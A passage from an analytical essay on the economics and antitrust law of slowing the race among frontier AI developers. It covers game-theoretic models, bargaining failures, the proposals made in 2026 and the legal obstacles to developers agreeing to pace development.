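In Gan's model, a small act of restraint by one developer doesn't always lead its rivals to slow down. When one developer holds back, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and become more cautious. But with three or more developers, the restraint also brings each rival closer to an even chance of winning, where a little extra speed improves its odds most. The first effect is larger, and rivals slow down, if the ratio of the prize to the value of a developer's business (Π/B) is greater than N(N−2), where N is the number of developers. With two developers, the rival therefore always slows down. With four, the rivals do so only if the prize is worth more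 than eight times a developer's business. Gan's main case, with three developers and a prize worth three times the business, is exactly on the boundary, so a very small cut in speed by one developer would leave the others' speed unchanged.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, as UChicago Harris describes it, a firm that can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. The commitment has to be credible because rivals have no reason to adjust to a promise the firm may drop next month. A public pledge that the firm's own board can revoke would probably not be enough.

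Despite their differences, both models show that a large enough commitment can slow the other developers. Gan also estimates how little this response might achieve. However, developers in Gan's model cannot change speed later, so it leaves out the restraint that may develop when rivals observe and respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine that possibility in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

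### Sharing every finding

Gan's most surprising result is that developers would slow to the pace a common rule would set if they all published their capability findings at once. They would all have the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and the contest would end.

The hazard externality would disappear too. When three developers work separately, one that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its earlier arrival but bears only a third of the danger. When they share everything, its extra research moves all three forward together, but by only a third as much. It then gets a third of the benefit and bears a third of the danger, so it compares V with r, as a common rule would.

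This works only if developers publish everything immediately. If a developer can delay publishing a finding by six months, or never publish it, it has a head start and part of the contest returns. The model also includes no reason for developers to publish, and one that kept its best idea to itself could take the lead. Some authority would have to make them publish, which might be as hard as limiting their speed.

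Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings and continue their own work in private. The only danger it counts is that AI systems escape their developers' control. Publishing the methods would let many more people build powerful models, including some who want to use them for attacks, and that harm would fall mainly on the public. The result is useful because it identifies the private lead as a source of risk, but it is a weak argument for publishing everything.

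Sharing findings is also different from revealing how strong each developer is. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams generally take more risks when they know one another's strength than when they know nothing, because a close rival gives the leader a reason to cut corners.

### What users gain from the race

One objection is that competition usually benefits customers through lower prices and better products, and Dziuda accepts that it often does. The payoffs in Gan's model don't include these benefits. Gan says that the common rule is best for the developers jointly but may not be best for society.

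Under such a rule, users would get more use out of existing models but wait longer for better ones. Developers that did almost no capability research could devote about 95% of their computing power to customers, compared with 45% when racing. In Gan's main case, users would wait 51 months longer for the most capable systems.

The wait lasts a little over four years and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. By a rough calculation that ignores discounting and the benefits of weaker models in the meantime, it is worthwhile if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed about six years of the benefits that the best AI would bring. In the 25% case, a common rule adds about two and a half years and cuts the risk by 21 points, so the threshold is about 12 years. A permanent loss of control would easily exceed either threshold. But if a four-year delay reduced the risk by only one percentage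 point, the threshold would be more than 400 years. The objection is therefore serious if the risk is small, but weak if Gan's inputs are right.

The model understates the downsides of slowing down because it leaves out users. But it also understates the benefits, because it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone but the developers. For a danger that could kill large numbers of people, the second omission seems much larger.

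In models that count lost production, the best slowdown can be far gentler. In one example in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), people are best off when investment in AI capacity is 14% below the level that competition produces, and deeper cuts make them worse off. When the economy has two sectors, people can be better off with more AI capacity than competition produces. The model covers how much AI to install and does not include a race for a prize, so it does not contradict Gan. But it is a reason not to treat a research share of 0.06% as a target.

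Reducing the number of developers involves a harder trade-off. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, but two companies could charge users more than three could, and would find it easier to keep others out. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention have warned it could mainly protect the rents of the leading companies. A rule on speed that applied to all developers would cut the risk further without removing any competitor, and they could still compete on price and service.

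## Why do developers not simply bargain the risk away?

In Gan's model, a common rule would make each developer more than three times as well off as racing does, and some leaders of these companies also seem to prefer coordination to racing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard.

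Enforcement is only part of the answer. Some obstacles would remain even if courts enforced every contract and lawyers worked for nothing.

### The fourth developer

Coase's example starts with the farmer and the cattle-raiser already bargaining. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, point out that a voluntary agreement has an earlier stage, in which each party decides whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. In their simple model of a public good, which benefits people whether or not they help pay for it, the results range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient.

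One more member can make an agreement to slow down worthwhile. Suppose, as in the earlier three-developer example, that each developer gains $60 million from speed and costs every other developer $40 million. If two developers agree to slow down, each gives up $60 million and avoids only $40 million in losses, so they would rather race. If the third joins them, each avoids $80 million in losses, so all three are better off slowing down.

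If there are only three developers, all three must sign for the agreement to hold. If one refuses, the other two go back to racing, so each has a reason to sign.

If there are four, three signatures are enough.

| How many of the four sign | Result for each signatory | Result for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | −60 | −60 |
| Three | −40 | +60 |
| Four | 0 | No outsiders |

Three developers would slow down even if the fourth did not, because they would each lose 40 instead of 60. The fourth can work this out, so it stays outside the agreement and makes 60 instead of the 0 it would get by signing. Each of the four would like to be the one that stays outside. If they must decide without knowing what the others will do, and all reason in the same way, the only equilibrium in which anyone signs is for each to sign with a probability of one half. At least three then sign in 5 cases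 out of 16, and all four race in the other 11.

The developers could add a clause cancelling the agreement unless all four sign, which would make every signature necessary again. But the clause works only if the fourth developer believes the others would enforce it. Once that developer has refused, the other three would do better to drop the clause and slow down anyway.

They could also pay the outsider to slow down. Its speed costs them 120 in total, so they could offer it anything from 60 to 120. That would end the race, but it would also guarantee at least 60 to whoever holds out, which makes signing early even less attractive. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) finds a similar temptation with club goods, which a group can withhold from outsiders. Some parties do better by letting the others provide the good and then negotiating for access. *Confining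 the Coase Theorem* (Paltseva and Ellingsen) concludes that free contracting is efficient between two parties but can fail among more than two if nobody has to take part.

Dixit and Olson also found that very small transaction costs can prevent the efficient outcome in their model. The agreement among developers can withstand higher costs. Each of the three signatories is $20 million better off than in a full race, so they would still sign unless lawyers and inspections cost each of them more than that. Having a few large parties helps in this respect, but it doesn't stop the fourth from holding out.

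### Agreements that come apart

Even if every developer joins the negotiations, they may not reach a stable agreement. Aivazian and Callen gave an example in 1981 in which two companies, A and B, pollute a third, C. The three can earn $40,000 between them if A and B close. A and B can earn $15,000 as a pair, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. However the three split the $40,000, at least one pair would receive less than it could earn without the third company.

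However A, B and C divide the $40,000, some pair can do better by leaving together. If A gets $4,000, B $9,000 and C $27,000, for example, A and B have $13,000 between them and could get more on their own. Giving every pair as much as it could get on its own would take $41,000. If the law makes A and B pay for their pollution, the problem disappears, because they close and have nothing to threaten C with. So liability can affect the outcome even when bargaining is free.

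An agreement among the four developers, like one among three, is stable if it lapses when anyone leaves. If the other three would keep going slowly after one left, keeping all four in would take 240, but the agreement produces a joint total of 0, so it would not be stable. A large enough penalty for leaving would also hold the group together if a court would enforce it.

### Secrets about what speed is worth

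A developer knows much more than its rivals about what its next model will earn. When B offers to pay A to slow down, A has a reason to exaggerate what it would be giving up, and B has a reason to play down what it would lose if A did not slow down. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that if each side's value is private, and neither can be sure that a deal is worth making, no bargaining procedure reaches every worthwhile deal unless an outsider subsidises it or somebody forces the parties to take part.

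In a standard example, A's gain from rushing and B's loss are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A should slow down whenever B's loss is larger than A's gain, which is half the time. Under the best possible procedure, they make a deal only when B's loss exceeds A's gain by at least 25, which happens 28% of the time.

This hurts the two companies less than it might seem, because the deals they miss are the least valuable to them, and they still get 84% of the total benefit. The public might lose far more. Private information prevents deals that are worth little to the developers, and a deal worth only 10 to them could have spared everyone else a loss of 300.

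The problem goes away if both sides know that slowing down is worthwhile. If A's gain is certainly below 50 and B's loss certainly above 60, a payment of 55 suits them both, whatever the exact figures. Whether bargaining reaches an efficient result may also depend on who holds which rights at the start, a question studied in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* (Segal and Whinston, 2013). If it does, who is liable can matter even between two companies that negotiate for free.

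### Paying a rival to lose

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005), by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, shows that bargaining can lead to an inefficient outcome even when no one has private information. In its model, each player can make binding promises, before anyone acts, to pay the others depending on what they all do. The outcome can still be inefficient because players may use the promises to gain an advantage over one another.

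The following two-developer example has this problem. Being left behind costs more than racing does.

| | B slows down | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 0, B 0 | A −70, B +60 |
| A rushes | A +60, B −70 | A −40, B −40 |

The best joint result is for both to slow down, and each might promise to pay the other for doing so. But A can do better by promising to hand back anything B pays it, and to pay B 31 if A rushes while B stays slow. A will then rush whatever B does. B can rush too and lose 40, or stay slow and lose 39, so it stays slow. A ends up with 29, compared with 0 if both had slowed down. B could do the same to A, so neither can rely on the original promises.

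This depends on the numbers. If A gains 60 by rushing and B loses 100 as a result, whatever B does, A would have to pay B at least 60 to stay slow, and would gain nothing. Requiring two developers to sign a single contract would also solve the problem, because neither could then change the payments alone, but the holdout problem would return with four developers.

### Restraint without a contract

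Developers may be able to slow down without a contract if each can see when another speeds up and respond by speeding up too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that is slower than a firm's top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

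In an illustrative example, a firm at full speed advances one step a year, and safety advances half a step. Each step multiplies the firm's own profits by about 2.7 and divides its rival's by about 2.6, so if both take a step, each firm's profits rise by only about 5%. The risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety.

| Risk of disaster while ahead of safety | What the firms can settle into |
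|---|---|
| Below 2.5% a year | Racing only |
| 2.5% to 50% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 50% a year | Pacing only |

Pacing here means that the firms advance together, no faster than safety does. Racing gains an extra half-step a year. When both firms race, their profits grow about 2.5 percentage points a year faster, so any risk above that level leaves both worse off. But if only one firm races, its profits grow about 50 points faster, and the risk has to reach that level before a firm will hold back while its rival races. The range between the two levels is wide in this example because most of what one firm gains, the other loses.

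In that range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can make that happen just by slowing down. In an example from the paper, a leader that lets a determined rival catch up and then resumes racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed down. That small loss is enough to deter the leader from slowing down.

Starting too late can also prevent restraint. In this model, the danger comes from having AI systems that are ahead of safety, so it continues during a pause until safety catches up. If safety is far behind, the firms would face that danger throughout a long pause, so they keep racing instead.

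Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and this secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh represent it as a fixed delay before a rival can see a firm's progress. A firm that breaks the pace gains a lead equal to the extra progress it makes during the delay, and keeps that lead even after its rival starts racing too. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 10% a year, pacing survives a delay of up to about seven and a half months if the annual risk is 5%, and about 19 months if it is 10%. Below 2.5%, pacing fails even if rivals can see each other's progress immediately, and above 50% it survives however long the delay. Between those levels, independent evaluators inside the companies, such as METR, could make pacing possible by reporting progress before release.

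### When a firm can only stop once

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes from developing new models rather than having them. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where continuing alone would not be worth the risk, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too.

If a firm stops racing and its rival learns of this late, the firm falls behind while the danger continues, so both may race indefinitely. The greater the danger, the longer the delay must be for this to happen. In the paper's example, continued racing would lead to disaster after one period on average, and the firms could race indefinitely only if the news took more than 15 periods on average to arrive. Disaster is so likely in this example that stopping is worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that the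 rival will follow.

Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that will never stop, whatever it sees. If the average delay is two periods, their formulas imply that the firms always race to disaster when each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is willing to stop. This threshold rises quickly as the danger falls, reaching about 44% when the risk per period is 45% lower.

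Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can even make a joint stop harder at first. Two firms that plan to stop on the same day may each be tempted to carry on until they have proof that the other has stopped, and the sooner that proof arrives, the less they lose by waiting for it. At some levels of trust, better monitoring therefore ruins a planned joint stop, and only much better monitoring makes it worthwhile to stop first.

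### Does the size of the disaster matter?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes, more bleakly, that a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter two players from racing. Each can be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence or can follow. Suppose that deploying costs 10, the prize is worth 100, success and disaster are equally likely, and each player loses 200 in a disaster. The leader expects half of 100, minus half of 200, minus 10, or −60. The follower gets none of the prize and expects −100. Leading is better by 40, although both players expect a loss. If each player lost 2,000 in a disaster, leading would still be better by 40, because a player bears the same loss whether it leads or follows.

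The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys at once and just as dangerously. If nobody deployed, both would get 0, far better than −60. The paper defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, and contrasts its result with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. In the two models by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm's restraint can also change what its rival does, and greater danger generally helps. The assumption that rivals respond to restraint seems to better fit an industry whose leaders watch one another's releases and talk publicly about slowing down together. It would be less accurate if a rival were secretive or determined to win whatever the danger.

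The paper proposes sharing the prize as one remedy. In the example, if the winner had to give the follower 40% of it, both roles would be worth −80, and with any larger share each player would prefer to let the other go first. The paper also predicts that verification will calm the early part of a race, but that near the end, a player that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

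### The layoff trap

Bargaining between companies can fail even over a much more ordinary harm, such as lost sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Laid-off workers have less to spend, which reduces sales across the whole industry. The firm that lays them off saves their wages but bears only its share of the lost sales.

In one set of values the paper uses, seven firms each save 70% of a worker's wage by replacing that worker. Each replacement also reduces the industry's sales by an amount equal to 35% of the wage, and the firm responsible bears a seventh of that loss, or 5% of the wage. Each further job is harder to automate. By the model's formulas, each firm replaces 65% of its workers, although the firms' combined profit would be highest if each replaced 35%. If six of them cooperated, they would cut back to 40%. The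 seventh would stay at 65% and gain about 50% more from automation than if it had joined them.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why the firms cannot bargain their way out. They apply to frontier developers to very different degrees.

The first reason is that a promise to hold back has to be enforced, because each firm profits from automating no matter what the others do. Developers have the same incentive to break their promises in Gan's model and in the example with payoffs of 60 and 40. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, however, developers want to hold back if their rivals will, provided the risk is high enough. The need for enforcement also counts more against informal promises than against bargaining in Coase's sense, which assumes that somebody will enforce the contract.

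The second reason, that the harm is spread so thinly over many firms that no single negotiation is worth the trouble, hardly applies here. There are three or four frontier developers, each has billions of dollars at stake, and they already know whom they would need to negotiate with.

The third applies best to AI developers. Just as rivals can't see how much of its work a firm has automated, they can't see how much computing power a developer devotes to research or how good its unreleased models are. Outsiders can observe new data centres and chip purchases, but the same chips can train a new model or serve customers.

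Finally, automation is expensive to reverse, so punishing a breach of an agreement later does not undo the harm. This is only partly true for AI developers. They can pause and restart training, and rivals can respond to a breach by speeding up, but the developer that cheated keeps what it learned.

### Merger

If bargaining between companies fails, a single owner could make the decision. In the layoff model, a monopolist bears the whole loss of sales and automates no more than is best for the industry. In Gan's model, too, a single developer would choose the same pace that a common rule would set.

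Smaller mergers may achieve nothing. If two of the four developers in the earlier example merged, each half would still gain 60 from speed and cost the other half only 40, so the merged company would keep rushing in both halves. A merger of three would slow down, because each part's speed would cost the other two a total of 80. But the developer left out would still gain its 60 from speed, so every owner would rather let the other three merge. The holdout problem therefore affects mergers as well as contracts.

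Even if all four developers merged, the new company would not take the harm to the public into account. Customers would lose the benefit of competition, and a newcomer could start the race again.

### Investors with a stake in several developers

Common ownership might give developers some of the same incentives without a merger. An investor with equal stakes in three developers would want all of them to slow down, because when one rushes, it gains 60 and the other two lose 80.

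Such investors exist. Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at about 27% in October 2025. The next month, it announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion. Google, itself a frontier developer, owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court filings reported at the time. Later funding rounds will have changed these percentages.

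Stakes of this size do little to change a developer's own decisions. If Google gains 60 by rushing and Anthropic loses 40 as a result, a 14% stake in Anthropic exposes Google to less than 6 of that loss. With three developers, one would have to own three-quarters of each rival before its share of their losses matched its gain from rushing. Google's shares in Anthropic also came without voting rights. An outside investor might be able to influence several developers at once, but it may not want them to slow down. Nvidia sells them chips, and if they slowed down it could easily lose more in sales than it gained from a safer portfolio.

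### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's 2018 Charter offers a different substitute for a bargain: a promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

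OpenAI's pledge avoids several obstacles to bargaining. OpenAI needs no one else's agreement and asks for no payment, so nobody can hold out or haggle over terms. If OpenAI kept its word, a race among three developers would become a race between two, which is considerably safer in Gan's model.

But OpenAI decides whether another project is safe enough and close enough, and it would have to do so when it had the most to gain from winning. It would also need to know how advanced a rival's unreleased models were. Investors who had paid for a chance at the lead would have strong reason to dispute its judgment. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing leading models and competing hard for the same customers. The pledge could even give rivals another reason to race, since the first project to get close would gain OpenAI's help as well as the lead.

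## Would the law let developers agree to slow down?

OpenAI's promise to step aside has a legal problem as well as practical ones. Antitrust law, which protects competition, lets a company decide on its own to stop competing. But OpenAI also promises to assist the other project, which would presumably have to accept the help. Nicholas Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* points out that the two might then have an agreement to restrict output, which US law could forbid.

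Most agreements to slow down could look like a cartel. In the earlier example, three developers each lose $20 million if all of them rush and break even if all slow down, so an agreement makes them $60 million better off together. Three companies with no safety problem could also make $60 million by agreeing to hold back their next models and charge more for the old ones. Both groups might sign the same contract, but the first gains by avoiding damage and the second by taking money from customers. A real slowdown would probably do some of both, since it would reduce the danger but make users wait.

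### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output.

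A joint pause is, in form, a promise by competitors not to develop or release products, so Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might condemn it per se, without weighing its effects on competition. Judges are more lenient when a product could not exist without some agreement, as when sports teams have to settle the rules of a game before they can play it. AI developers would struggle to use that argument because they already sell models without any such agreement.

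Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the cases differ mainly in scale.

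Even if a federal official promises not to sue, state attorneys general and customers still can, and a customer who wins can collect three times the loss. If a court found that a six-month slowdown made 10 million subscriptions worth $2 a month less, the loss would be $120 million and the developers would owe $360 million.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984 to encourage joint research, gives companies that work together some antitrust protection. If companies sign a contract to do research, testing or production together, courts must judge the arrangement under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. Organisations that set technical standards get similar treatment. But the Act does not cover agreements that restrict the supply of products or divide up a market. It would probably protect developers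 that tested one another's models for weaknesses, but not developers that agreed to pause.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It exempts agreements that improve products or technology and share the benefit with consumers, provided they restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough of it in place. The lawyer Stijn Huijts concludes that developers may be able to discuss common safety standards if doing so does not stop other companies from entering the market or expanding. They would have more trouble defending an agreement that limited output or protected established companies.

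### From incident reports to side payments

The more an agreement restricts what each developer makes, the greater the legal risk. The rough ranking below draws on Felstead's work, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

| Agreement | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Low | Companies may already share technical reports of cyberattacks if they leave out prices and business plans |
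| Joint testing | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones | Access to an unreleased model can reveal a rival's plans |
| Common safety standards | Low to moderate | A standard can shut out smaller companies |
| Conditional pause | High | It keeps products from customers |
| Cap on research computing | High | It limits how fast rivals can improve, even if no model has failed a test |
| Paying a rival to slow | Very high | The payment is evidence of an agreement and buys a competitor's restraint |

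In a conditional pause, developers stop work on a model that fails a safety test, and on others like it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described four ways to arrange one. A developer that pauses alone under public pressure takes little legal risk because it has made no agreement. A developer that pauses because a statute requires it is also safe, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. A contract among the developers is the riskiest option. As a compromise, each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor and pause whenever the auditor reported that its model or a rival's had failed a test. Felstead finds this easier to defend, though one company's failure would still hold back another company's product.

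Enforcement makes the legal problem worse. To prevent free riding, developers would need firm commitments, notice of one another's failures, inspections and penalties. Felstead observes that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Holland & Knight suggests that a court would view developers more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research but set their own timetables. In Gan's model, however, developers that do more safety research use some of the added safety to go faster. The agreements that are safest in court therefore do the least to slow the race. Gan's common rule, a cap on research computing, is near the bottom of the table, and Coase's remedy, in which B pays A 80 to slow down, is in the last row.

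The law may also deter agreements that a court would allow. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that uncertainty alone can deter a cautious company. Companies have some reason to worry. In April 2026, after reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said his team monitored the AI industry for such cooperation, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

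Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies but would like Congress to amend the research Act to allow pauses that address a specific danger, are limited in time and are open to review. Congress could also pass a law modeled on the 2015 one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Even without Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share federal antitrust enforcement, could replace the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines would not have helped much, because they presumed joint research lawful if at least three independent projects could serve as substitutes, and an agreement among all the frontier developers would leave none. A company can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a particular plan.

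### September 2026

The question became urgent on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI's growing part in building its successors and the Hugging Face breach had convinced him that capabilities were advancing too fast. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each developer with the access of an employee, and immediately committed Anthropic to this. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, without halting it, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

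Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Musk said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Three days later OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that the companies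 needed no waiver.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, was less friendly. Speaking for himself on 15 September, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", as reported in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But he had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he does not oppose all guidance. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, also thought existing law was enough. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any developer with a concern, and his department was considering new guidance.

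On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California, on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that an agreement to go slower than competition would require makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for rules (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

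The subscribers first have to prove that there was an agreement. Their main evidence is the exchange of 12 September and a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Praising a rival's essay does not amount to promising to act on it, and Musk's remark that research would probably not slow counts against the subscribers' claim. Courts also do not treat companies as conspirators merely because each adjusts to what the others do. The private talks that Lehane described could matter more, depending on what the companies said in them. No court appears to have ruled on the case by early December.

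In the same month, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. The exemption had reportedly gone into the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. It would protect cooperation that already carried the least legal risk, but would not cover an agreement to slow down.

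### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company. Earlier that month, he had called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend), have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and give an independent board committee oversight of the results. The companies accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

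The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not mention speed. Gan therefore finds that it leaves the incentive to race unchanged. A developer will accept a month of delay only if it reduces risk by enough. The reduction required depends on the number of developers, the discount rate, the size of the prize and how much a lead improves the odds of winning it, and auditors change none of these.

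The audits might make safety research more productive, but the developers in Gan's model would respond by speeding up. A 25% gain in productivity would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% at their old speed, but only to 66% at their new one. Writing the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but still let each developer choose its own speed.

Auditing may be the most useful part of the accord, but Gan does not model how well it works. Auditors could let developers see one another's progress, which they need in order to hold back without a contract, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Such restraint is also easier to defend in court, because nobody has promised anything. But the accord does not require the companies to publish what their auditors find, and an auditor that privately passed information between rivals would look much like the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's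 scheme. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Gan notes that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns of their own.

### From a waiver to a law

AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The request went well beyond the "narrow waiver" in Amodei's essay. Anthropic's draft safety bill, which leaked in the autumn, would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the bill left out Amodei's ideas on pacing because the company was still working out whether they could become law. The blogger thezvi reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

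On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers on whether developers needed special protection to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One wanted the Justice Department to answer companies' questions promptly, but warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, partly because of the engineers' case, and thought agencies had no expertise in doing so. One business group invited these opinions, so they are weak evidence of what antitrust lawyers in general believe.

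At the end of November, Amodei outlined a law in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, limit how quickly AI can be used to improve AI, and tie the pace of development to progress in safety. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or use if safeguards fell behind. Companies that followed the rules would remain liable for any harm they caused.

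A law of this kind would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the developers would be obeying the government instead of an agreement with one another. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Legislation would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement, which is one thing critics of the proposals dislike about it.

### Safety or rents?

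The case for an exemption is strongest for agreements on speed. A developer that slows down alone falls behind, a contract with its rivals might be illegal, and guidance from federal officials cannot protect it from private lawsuits. The subscribers sued within a week of Amodei's essay. The case is much weaker for sharing information and testing models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and OpenAI and its rivals were already holding safety talks without a waiver.

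Critics fear that the leading companies want protection from competition. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls Amodei's plan a way to raise rivals' costs, because governments would impose on everyone the evaluators that Anthropic has chosen for itself. The newspaper likens Amodei to both sides of the American alliance of "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists wanted bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers wanted them because the bans shut the legal shops. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

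Expensive evaluators would be one such barrier. Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 but twice the revenue of a company earning $100 million a year. A smaller company would presumably need a much cheaper evaluation. Amodei also says the rules should target frontier companies, which would spare most start-ups until they approached the frontier.

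The critics' argument is weaker for a slowdown by itself, because a pause protects the leaders' rents only if something also stops the followers from catching up. This is why Ferguson was suspicious of combining an exemption with new regulation, and why it matters whom a rule covers. A cap on computing that only the largest developers would reach leaves smaller ones free to gain on them, while a costly licence for everyone who trains a model holds the smaller ones back. If the leaders supported the cap and opposed the licence, that would be good evidence that they were worried about safety.

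Their position on China is less revealing. Amodei wants to block chip exports to China and Chinese remote access to data centres. That would protect Anthropic from some of its cheapest competitors, but anyone who sincerely feared a careless rival catching up during a slowdown might ask for the same thing.

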